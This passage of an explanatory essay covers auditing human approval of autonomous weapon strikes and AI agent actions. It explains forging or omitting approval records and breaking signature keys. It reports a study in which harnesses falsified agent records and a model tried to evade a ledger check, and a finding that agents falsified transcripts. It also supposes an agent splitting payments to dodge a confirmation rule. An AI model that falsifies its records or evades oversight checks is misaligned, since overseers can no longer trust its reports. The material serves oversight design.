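Altmann says that cheating and countermeasures against it still need systematic study, and that the glass boxes still have to be developed and tested, which could begin with simulations. Gubrud and Altmann called their version a "conceptual sketch". Both papers nevertheless contain at least partial answers to the most obvious objections.

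An air force could stage the approvals by seating someone at a console to press the control whenever the software picked a target. Gubrud and Altmann aim only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. The staged operator would have to use a personal key, and national law would require soldiers to refuse illegal orders and report violations, so every extra operator is another possible witness. Staging also takes people, which is why Altmann is suspicious of too many separate swarms. A force that attacks with 40 swarms at once needs about 40 operators on video.

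This makes it hard to stage approvals on a large scale, but the record of a single staged approval could pass every check, because the hand, key and video would all be real. Perry's warhead system also depends on truthful entries, but it is less vulnerable to this problem because both governments already need accurate inventories, since losing track of a warhead would be dangerous. An air force needs to know how many missiles it has left, but it doesn't have the same need for an accurate record of who chose the targets.

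The console could instead issue the command by itself, and its glass box would hash and time-stamp that command just as it would an operator's. The main safeguard is the camera, because a command at 14:02:17.0 is suspicious if the video shows no hand on the control at that moment. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that the treaty could require two unmistakable actions, one to select the target where there is any doubt and another to start the attack, with some exchange between operator and system to confirm them. The treaty could also ban control by brain-computer interface, which would give the camera no visible action to record. These rules help only if the video is real, and an air force might feed the box fabricated video at the time of the strike.

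Many drones attack by crashing into the target, which destroys the glass box on board. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Both records would then come from the station, so an air force that controlled the station's data could falsify both. The drone's last moments may also go unrecorded, which is when the drone at Zaporizhzhia reportedly chose its target. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work, as do those for the automatic defences against incoming missiles that the scheme would still allow. These defences fire without a command for each shot, so every lawful shot would fail the time check.

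Jamming can cut the radio link. If the link fails before the command, Gubrud and Altmann's rules almost certainly require the operator to refuse to use the weapon, because the operator no longer has positive control of it. If the link fails just after the command, the drone fires lawfully but never receives the identifier, so its record looks like that of an autonomous strike. Neither version of the scheme has a rule for this case.

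Perry's system has a procedure for exceptions that could help. If a blizzard holds up a train carrying a warhead for longer than the treaty allows, the owner can't prove that it followed the rules. It marks the update as an exception and gives the reason, and the other country either accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission. An air force could report a lost link in the same way. The treaty body would have to watch how often it did so, because a force that reported losing the link in a third of its strikes would either have a serious jamming problem or be using lost links as an excuse.

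A state at war could also refuse to cooperate. Gubrud and Altmann rely mainly on the state's own interest in disclosure, because sealed records would let it refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. For serious suspicions, they list private talks, formal consultations, the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, withdrawal from the treaty, which they warn would be highly provocative. The Security Council is a weak threat against its five permanent members, because each can veto its decisions. Remote downloads would at least put the hashes out of the state's reach during the war, so inspectors could still check records handed over later by a new government, or by the same one under pressure.

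Altmann considers political will a bigger obstacle than technology or cost, since armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the Geneva decision of 21 November 2026 gives governments two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and they agreed on that verb after some objected to "negotiate".

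States could use sealed records before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests a voluntary arrangement in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. If a rival accused an air force of an autonomous strike, the air force could release its video of that strike, and the intermediary could confirm that the video existed before the accusation.

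## Checking whether an approval was forged

The intermediary can confirm that the video existed before the accusation, but not that operator 12 gave the order. Somebody else may have used the operator's key, account or face. (If a false display tricked the operator, the signature is genuine and the tests for forgery find nothing.)

### Keys in the wrong hands

If a thief takes operator 12's smart card, the operator will probably notice within a day. A copied key is harder to notice because the operator still has the card. The copy produces valid signatures, so detecting it takes other evidence, such as an order signed while the operator was on leave. Many WebAuthn tokens also sign a counter that rises with each use. If a count of 412 arrives after a count of 415, two devices probably hold the same key. A chip that never releases its key makes copying much harder, and a PIN makes a stolen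 card less useful.

Colleagues also share credentials for convenience. One operator may log in at 08:00 and leave the console open for whoever sits down next. The log then shows one person approving strikes for 14 hours, perhaps while door records show that person was outside the building. Asking for a fingerprint at every approval helps if it takes only a second or two, but staff will find a way around it if it takes a minute.

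Some secret keys are so easy to guess that an attacker doesn't need to steal them. In October 2026 browsers blocked eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouched for websites' keys. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that one of the secret keys, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four. In the earlier notation, the public key was *Q = 4G*, so anyone who tried *G*, *2G*, *3G* and *4G* would have found the secret. eMudhra had created the keys at a ceremony in April 2025, and the flaw remained for 18 months despite two independent audits. The company said that nobody had exploited it.

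A forger who had the certificate issuer's key could certify a new key as an operator's and sign orders with it, without touching the operator's card. If certificates were recorded in a public log, as in Certificate Transparency, the operator could spot the false certificate. Inspectors should also test the issuer's keys, since watching them being generated may not be enough.

### The Post Office Horizon case

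An administrator may be able to write an entry in someone else's name without a key. The best-known example of false attribution by computer is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran branches as independent businesspeople, generally had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. In 2010 a court convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey and jailed her.

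For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely, which made the subpostmaster the obvious suspect when the accounts showed a shortfall. About 550 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some inserted entries could look like the subpostmaster's own. The court also found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls many times.

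The judgment means that an entry under a subpostmaster's name did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it, though it doesn't mean that Fujitsu's staff caused most of the shortfalls. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

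A hash chain would not have protected the subpostmasters, because it would have preserved Fujitsu's entries just as it preserved theirs. They needed a rule that Fujitsu's staff could act only under their own names, and a log of those actions that the staff couldn't edit. Signing each branch entry with a key on the subpostmaster's card would also have helped, since an entry inserted at Fujitsu would have lacked the signature. But Fujitsu supplied the software on the branch terminals, which might have sent the card a different entry to sign, and signatures would not have corrected the bugs.

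Zhao's email firm has a similar weakness. An administrator of the authorization server could create a grant in alvarez's name, and the mail gateway would accept it. If a separate system notifies alvarez of every grant, alvarez can object to a forged one the same day, while the other logs still exist.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Subpostmasters therefore had to find evidence of a fault in a system whose records the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it after a review by the Law Commission.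 *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect.

In early 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on reform. It worried that making prosecutors prove the reliability of every device would delay trials, and it asked whether the law should distinguish text messages from evidence that software generates. On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the change in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing Horizon and the spread of deepfakes.

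Neither a consultation nor a proposed amendment changes the law, and the government that ran the consultation left office in 2026. Anyone who expects to use an approval log in an English court should check which rule applies at the time. Under the presumption, if an entry names operator 12, that operator might have to show that the system was faulty. The operator therefore needs a right to see the administrators' logs and the list of known bugs.

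### Coercion and fabricated recordings

If someone forces operator 12 to approve a strike at gunpoint, the key, the PIN and the fingerprint are all genuine. The only trace may be an odd time or place, or a second person at the edge of the video. Some alarm systems accept a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. A console could do the same and withhold the order. A duress signal recorded at the time is also better evidence than a claim of coercion a year later, though an operator could send a false one to prepare an excuse. Requiring a second approver in another building is a stronger safeguard because the attacker has to threaten both people at once.

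Fabricated video can falsely show someone giving an approval. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A recording of that call would have appeared to show the financial officer approving the payments. But there would have been no signature from the officer's key, so a rule that only signed approvals count would have stopped the fraud.

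A forger can also fabricate the recording meant to support a signature. If the console sends out the recording's hash within seconds of the strike, the forger has to prepare the fake beforehand or generate it live. A treaty body could make that harder by placing a lamp that flashes a random pattern in the camera's view, because the fake would need matching reflections on the operator's hands. The lamp will probably work less well as video generation gets faster. A camera that signs its own footage has a simpler weakness, since someone can point it at a screen playing the fake.

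People can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 Autopilot crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, an argument the judge called deeply troubling. An early hash also helps in such cases, because anyone who calls the video fake must explain how somebody made it that quickly.

### Backdating, and why a stolen key endangers old records

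A signature doesn't prove when an order was signed, because the signer can enter any date. An air force that lacks an order for 12 May can write one in December and set the computer's clock back before signing it. A careless forger may include details that don't fit the false date. In 2017 investigators in Pakistan rejected a document dated February 2006 because its typeface, Calibri, did not go on general release until 2007, although test versions existed earlier. A backdated order might cite a version of the engagement rules that the force did not adopt until July. A careful forger would avoid such mistakes, so a verifier needs a timestamp or checkpoint from an outside party.

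Because of the same weakness, a stolen key endangers old records as well as new ones. Suppose somebody copies operator 12's key on 3 September and the operator reports it on 20 September. The thief can sign an order dated 12 May, and its signature will be as valid as the one on the real order from that day. Without outside evidence of time, the verifier has to doubt everything the operator ever signed. A dishonest operator could exploit this by leaking the key on purpose and then disowning an embarrassing order.

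If the treaty body received the hash of the real order on 12 May, the theft doesn't cast doubt on that order, because the thief had no key until September. Orders whose hashes first arrived between 3 and 20 September are doubtful, and the verifier should reject any that arrived later. In practice, the date of the theft is often a guess. For eMudhra's weak keys, the doubtful period would have to start with the ceremony in April 2025, even though the weakness was discovered 18 months later.

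### What factoring does to RSA signatures

Breaking a signature algorithm has the same effect as stealing every key that uses it. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and a second number *e*. Anyone who finds *p* and *q* can compute the secret number *d*, for which *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Leaving out the padding that real systems add, the signature on a hash *z* is

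*s = zᵈ mod N*, and the checker confirms that *sᵉ mod N = z*

Here "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. With *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, *N* is 33 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 20. If *e* is 3, *d* is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The signature on *z* = 4 is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16, and 16³ mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone could forge this signature, because 33 is easy to factor.

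Signatures made with old keys also become forgeable as computers and methods for breaking the keys improve. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, describes using a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key of E-Certify, a defunct Canadian certificate authority that Netscape's browser trusted in 1999. Anyone with the factored key could now sign a certificate dated 1999, and only records from the time could show that it was forged.

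The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one of 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits with the company's AI model, Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Weis warned that many organizations with large numbers of data-centre graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys, according to Ivezic (2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

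The standard formula for the best published factoring method supports that warning. By that formula, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much, which is why Ivezic still considers it out of reach for ordinary computers. These estimates assume that no better method is found. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found methods that take less work, one for factoring 1024-bit keys and one for forging their signatures. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

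### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run or supply national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST.

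The companies have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies don't intend to publish the methods. The public also doesn't know what an attack would cost or whether somebody else found the weaknesses first. This last gap is the most serious for an approval record, because a verifier can't name a date before which forgery was impossible.

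The NSA tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. It still accepts P-384 and 3072-bit RSA, and sometimes 2048-bit RSA for older equipment. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3072-bit RSA, so the list might look the same without any new attack.

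Google's announcement the next day favours Valsorda's reading. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the 256-bit curve P-256 from 15 March 2027. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) notes that Chrome still trusts the authorities' 2048-bit RSA keys, which experts had rated weaker than P-256. Garrett concludes that P-256 is probably bad but that outsiders can't say how bad.

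A designer doesn't need to settle this before acting. The drone's signing method, described earlier, uses a curve of about this size and a secret key of nearly 80 digits.

| Signature algorithm | Public position on 6 December 2026 | Use for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1024 bits | Large organizations can probably forge signatures | None. Old signatures need outside evidence of time |
| P-256 and Ed25519 (256-bit curves) | Probably weakened, by an unknown amount | Replace first |
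| RSA, 2048 bits | No known practical attack | Only where older equipment supports nothing better |
| RSA, 3072 bits, and P-384 | The NSA accepts both for now | A stopgap |
| ML-DSA (post-quantum) | The two companies say their findings don't affect it | New keys |

Changing the signing algorithm may require new hardware. Garrett notes that most TPM security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. A missile gate with such a chip could switch to RSA, which signs more slowly, but it would need a new chip for ML-DSA.

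### Keeping signatures valid for decades

A signed strike order may have to resist forgery for decades, while a website login has to do so for only a few seconds. A court may need to verify the order in 2056, so the designer of the signature system has to plan for algorithms that fail before then.

NIST published standards for two post-quantum signature methods in 2024. ML-DSA's security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA's depends only on hash functions. Both produce much longer signatures than ECDSA on P-256, which produces 64 bytes. Signatures from the largest version of ML-DSA are 4,627 bytes, and those from SLH-DSA are at least 7,856. The added length hardly matters for an air wing that fires three missiles a day, but a firm that logs a million approvals would need several more gigabytes of storage.

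Post-quantum methods can fail too. In July 2026 researchers used Claude to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack on a weaker version of HAWK recovers keys and signs real messages within a few hours, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. Anthropic later published a theoretical attack on lattice problems, but SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) says it has little practical relevance because it would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

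The operator can therefore sign each order with two algorithms, so that a forger has to break both. The verifier must reject any order that doesn't have both signatures, or a forger could leave out the one that is harder to forge. The two algorithms should rely on different mathematics, as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA do. Pairing RSA with P-384 would add less protection, because a large quantum computer could break both.

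For records that already exist, the remedy is to renew their timestamps before the old algorithm fails. Suppose operator 12 signed an order in May 2026 with P-256, and a timestamping service dated it with a signed timestamp, *T₁*. The archive now computes

*h = H(order ‖ signature ‖ T₁)*

and gets a new timestamp, *T₂*, on *h* from a service that signs with ML-DSA. If ML-DSA looks weak in 2041, the archive adds *T₃* in the same way with a newer algorithm. A verifier in 2056 works backwards. *T₃* shows that *T₂* existed in 2041, before anyone could forge ML-DSA, and *T₂* shows that the order, its signature and *T₁* existed in December 2026.

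Renewal doesn't repair anything that was already forged. If someone could secretly break P-256 before December, both the signature and *T₁* may be forged, and *T₂* would preserve the forgery. A treaty body that has kept the order's hash in its own files since May can still show that the order existed by then, because comparing two hashes involves no signature. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for contains no hash functions.

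Renewing many records takes little work while their hash function is secure. The archive can put a million orders in a Merkle tree and get one new timestamp for the root. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to read every order again and hash it with a new function, so it must still have the original files and the keys to any that it encrypted.

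## Looking for actions that left no record

Renewed timestamps can keep an order verifiable until 2056, but only if somebody logged it. An air force that wants to hide an autonomous strike can leave it out of the log instead of forging an approval, and every signature and hash in the log will still verify.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no way of reading such a log can solve this problem. Suppose a firm's agent sent two emails in March, *a* and *b*, and a person approved both beforehand. In a second version, the agent also sent *c*, which nobody approved and its team left out of the log. The log is the same in both versions, with only *a* and *b* and the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second version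 and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

The proof applies to any log that the audited party writes, because that party may always have left out one more action. Outside checkpoints don't help, since they cover only the entries the firm chose to log. Numbering the entries doesn't help either if the firm assigns the numbers, because it can number *a* and *b* and leave *c* out of the log. Numbers would help if the mail gateway assigned one to each email on its way out, but the gateway would then be keeping a second record.

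The gateway's delivery log does distinguish the two versions, because it lists *c* only in the second. It doesn't show whether anyone approved *c*, so the auditor still has to check the grant log.

The gateway can't list an email that left by another route, so Zhao includes "no action bypassed every recorded path" among the things an auditor can't establish by comparing records.

### The fourth email

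In state E of Zhao's email case, the agent's log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path. Someone may also have deleted the entry and rebuilt the hash chain, which would still pass verification because no outside party held a checkpoint. Or a person may have sent the email, because people share the account with the agent.

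The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email. The missing grant is a breach only if the agent sent the email, since policy P-7 doesn't apply to emails that people send themselves. The verdict on the email is therefore undecidable. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which program sent each message. Giving the agent an account that no person can use would also work and probably be simpler.

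Zhao recommends comparing the two logs in both directions. Accountants do the same when they test whether a company's books include every transaction and whether every transaction in the books took place.

| Where the email appears | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Agent's log and gateway | The email left the firm, and the auditor can look for its grant |
| Gateway only | The agent's log is incomplete, or somebody else sent the email |
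| Agent's log only | The email never left, or it left by a route that avoids the gateway |
| Neither | Nothing, even if the agent sent the email |

### A test with falsified agent records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second record helps. It studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and carry messages between the AI model and its tools. A harness usually writes the only record of what happened. The study found that none of the sixteen agent frameworks it examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models from two vendors reached that result by reading the source code, but no human annotator rechecked it.

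The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looks complete. In one set of tests, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked calls that the model had made.

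Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They made one change to each of 115 records, removing something, rewriting something or adding something that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of people then read the altered and original versions.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
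| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best at telling altered versions from originals, but it noticed only about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also called two in five originals altered. Omissions were especially hard to detect. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models may be better at noticing clumsy edits, but they can't find an omission that left no trace in the text.

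The researchers kept a second record, a ledger outside the harness, which logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. A script compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did find tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

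With no false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a firm that checked 10,000 records a month would face about 350 false alarms. In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules fixed beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of those 37 ended with a tool's output that the harness had never sent back to the model, so the ledger of messages didn't contain it. With exemptions added afterwards, the script flagged only one unaltered record. An auditor should therefore test the rules on known good records in each format before accusing anyone.

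The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false text that the script would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the script checked only that the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. After a one-line repair that let each ledger entry match only one sentence, the model failed in 50 further attempts. The repaired script was slightly more prone to false alarms.

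The ledger's location also matters. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record, so the ledger of messages recorded the false pass. The ledger of programs had separately logged the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. For a payment or a strike, the equivalent would be a record made at the point where the money is sent or the missile is launched.

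The study covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. It also assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest, which an outside auditor can't assume of a firm that runs its own ledger. A copy held by another company can help the auditor check it. The model's provider had stored all 708 calls from the strictest test, and its copies matched the ledger exactly.

The researchers answered the products' confirmation requests in advance, so no person approved anything during the runs. This is the bigger limit for evidence of approval. A click on an "approve" button may not appear in either the messages to the model or the list of programs, so the second record of approvals has to come from another source, such as the authorization server or the approver's phone.

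METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

### Evidence from the battlefield

A rival state has no independent computer log to check, such as one from a mail gateway, because the air force owns every computer between the operator and the missile. Independent evidence has to come from wreckage, craters, witnesses, and video or radar data from the side under attack.

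Such evidence often shows that a strike happened but not who carried it out. Wes Bryant, who directed airstrikes for the US Air Force, argues in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) that outside counts of civilian deaths often rely on social media and anonymous tips, and that enemies plant false reports. In Syria, where several air forces were bombing, people on the ground often couldn't tell whose bomb had hit them. Bryant was defending the American military against its critics, but the difficulty is real and resembles that of the shared email account.

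Kallenborn argues that inspectors should concentrate on how armies use drones in combat. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers, so investigators have plenty to examine. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Specialists can trace its parts and work out what its software does. If the flight log showed an attack at 03:12 on 9 May, inspectors could look for a matching order in the air force's log, as the auditor did with the fourth email.

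Examining a recovered drone works less well for military models than for commercial ones, because investigators already know the components and software of many commercial models. Encryption and self-destruct charges make it harder still. The enemy also usually finds the drone first, and could alter its data before showing it to anyone. A hash of the flight log, sent to the treaty body before the drone was lost, would expose such changes, but only for the part of the flight it covered.

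Kallenborn also suggests measuring reaction times. If a vehicle comes out from behind a building and a drone turns towards it a twentieth of a second later, no person made that choice. The observer would have to know when the drone could first detect the vehicle, which takes good sensors in the right place. And a slow reaction isn't evidence of a human decision, because a programmer can add a two-second delay.

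A swarm's size is another clue to autonomy, since hundreds of drones that respond together to events are unlikely to each have a person steering them. Kallenborn concedes that drones following preprogrammed routes can look similar, and that arms-control experts worry little about that kind of autonomy, so he looks for changes in response to events. Even those are ambiguous, because a swarm that scatters to avoid gunfire may still be flying towards targets a person picked.

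Kallenborn would add intercepted orders, training and stated policy to this evidence, and he doesn't expect forensics to settle every case. Forensic evidence can sometimes contradict a government's claim about a particular strike, but it can hardly support a claim about every strike, because nobody recovers every drone.

### 300 strikes from five consoles

Outsiders can sometimes find missing approvals by counting. Suppose a state under attack records 300 drone strikes in ten minutes, and the attacking air force has declared five control consoles. Each console would have had to handle 60 strikes, or one every ten seconds.

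Ten seconds is enough time to press a button, so the count alone doesn't prove that any drone acted by itself. The count is more useful when compared with the air force's own records. If these show that each approval took about 40 seconds, five consoles could have produced only 75 approvals in ten minutes, which leaves 225 strikes to be explained.

The air force could not answer that its operators had approved the targets an hour earlier, because under the order format described above, the missile must leave within about 40 seconds of the drone's request for an order. Those 40 seconds would raise the average time per strike only from 10 to about 10.7 seconds. If the air force claimed that it had used 50 consoles, which would allow 100 seconds per strike, it would be admitting to 45 consoles that it never declared.

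The attacked state could have miscounted, perhaps by including artillery shells or counting one explosion twice. Even if only 150 of the 300 strikes were real, that would be twice as many as the five consoles could have approved at 40 seconds each. An air force that spread the same 300 strikes over a day would escape this test, because each console would have 24 minutes per strike.

### Evasion by definition

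A government can also keep a strike out of the record by deciding that the rules don't cover it. It can do this because international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). National definitions can change too. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive on these weapons. A treaty that borrowed the directive's definition would have to specify which version it meant.

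The glass boxes and missile gates described earlier cover only weapons that the owner has registered or fitted with them. To find unregistered drones, investigators can compare the serial numbers of drones they recover with the register. If 5 percent of an air force's drones were unregistered, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The air force could bias the sample by fitting self-destruct charges only to the unregistered drones. It could also blame another force that flies the same model.

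Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would still allow automatic defences against incoming missiles, so a government could claim this exemption for an attack mode by describing it as defence. National rules also have exceptions. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before their development and deployment, but the Department says this doesn't apply to weapons that meet "specific exemptions".

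The American air war in Syria is a useful comparison, although people ordered those strikes. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) explains that planned strikes went through a process involving lawyers and estimates of civilian harm, but strikes in self-defence could skip it. One Air Force officer told The New York Times that self-defence accounted for about 80 percent of US sorties by late 2018. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), officials also told the Times that a secret unit called Talon Anvil had improperly claimed self-defence on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting.

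Bryant rejects this account in the Lieber Institute article. He points out that the rules set no maximum distance, since a column of armed trucks may be about to attack from miles away. He also says that a senior officer approved every strike or delegated the authority to do so. The 80 percent figure can't settle the dispute, because it is one officer's estimate and heavy ground fighting would produce many genuine cases of self-defence.

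Missing records made the dispute harder to resolve. According to Waldman and Paradis, a RAND study found that the team tracking civilian harm received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. They propose an automatic, independent audit of strikes that skip the normal process. Such an audit would also suit a weapon with a defensive mode. Its recorder could log every switch into that mode and the sensor data on the incoming threat, so inspectors could check whether there had been a threat.

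Under the US definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers them. An article in War on the Rocks argues for focusing on the person who authorizes force before a weapon is deployed. On that view, one signature before take-off might cover every attack that follows.

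In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then identify and prioritize targets themselves. Whether this counts as human selection depends on the definition. It may qualify under the American one, but under the invented engagement rule 4, which requires an order for each target, an auditor would find fewer orders than attacks. A treaty that allows operators to approve groups of targets should at least require the order to list the group's members, limit the number of attacks and expire before the group is likely to break up.

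In the same way, firms can make an approval cover more than the approver agreed to. P-7 requires a grant to name the email's recipient, but the recipient may be a mailing list. If alvarez approves one email to a list with three members, and someone adds 500 more before the agent sends it, the grant, the address and the attachment hash will all match.

**Actions reclassified as minor.** Military Times' *The U.S. military's stats on deadly airstrikes are wrong* (2017) compared two American counts of airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2016. The Air Force's public database listed 615, while a military spokesman in Afghanistan reported 1,071. The database left out 456 attacks by Army helicopters and drones. A senior Army official said he would not consider Apache helicopters' "close combat attacks" in support of ground troops to be airstrikes.

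Another official told Military Times that nobody was trying to hide the strikes, and that the military had always counted them this way. That may well be true, since a spokesman volunteered the full figure. But Congress and researchers had relied on the database, and an auditor who checked every entry in it would have found nothing wrong. Reporters discovered the gap only when they obtained a second count that used a broader definition.

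An AI agent could exploit the same kind of boundary. If payments over $500 need a person's confirmation, it could split a $2,000 payment into five of $400. An auditor who added up the payments to each payee in the bank's records would find this.

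## Judging whether the approver was given true and sufficient information

An auditor who has found every action and matched each one with a genuine order still has to ask why the approver gave it. Suppose operator 12's display correctly shows track 7 and its coordinates, and the operator signs an order to fire because a report misidentifies a bus as a rocket launcher. The key, display, log and gate all worked, so every check on them succeeds.

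The operator's reasons can be bad in four ways.

| Problem | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | An enemy transmitter imitates a launcher's radar, so the drone's receiver places a launcher where the bus is | A different kind of sensor, such as a camera |
| True data misread | The video is genuine, but an analyst mistakes luggage on the roof for launch tubes | The original video and another reader |
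| True data chosen to mislead | The operator gets two clips in which the vehicle looks military, but not the one in which children climb aboard | The missing clip |
| Persuasive advice | An AI assistant shows all three clips and argues for firing | The full advice, and tests of how operators decide without it |

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's own data contradicted this. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation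 into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner had climbed steadily until the missiles hit it.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
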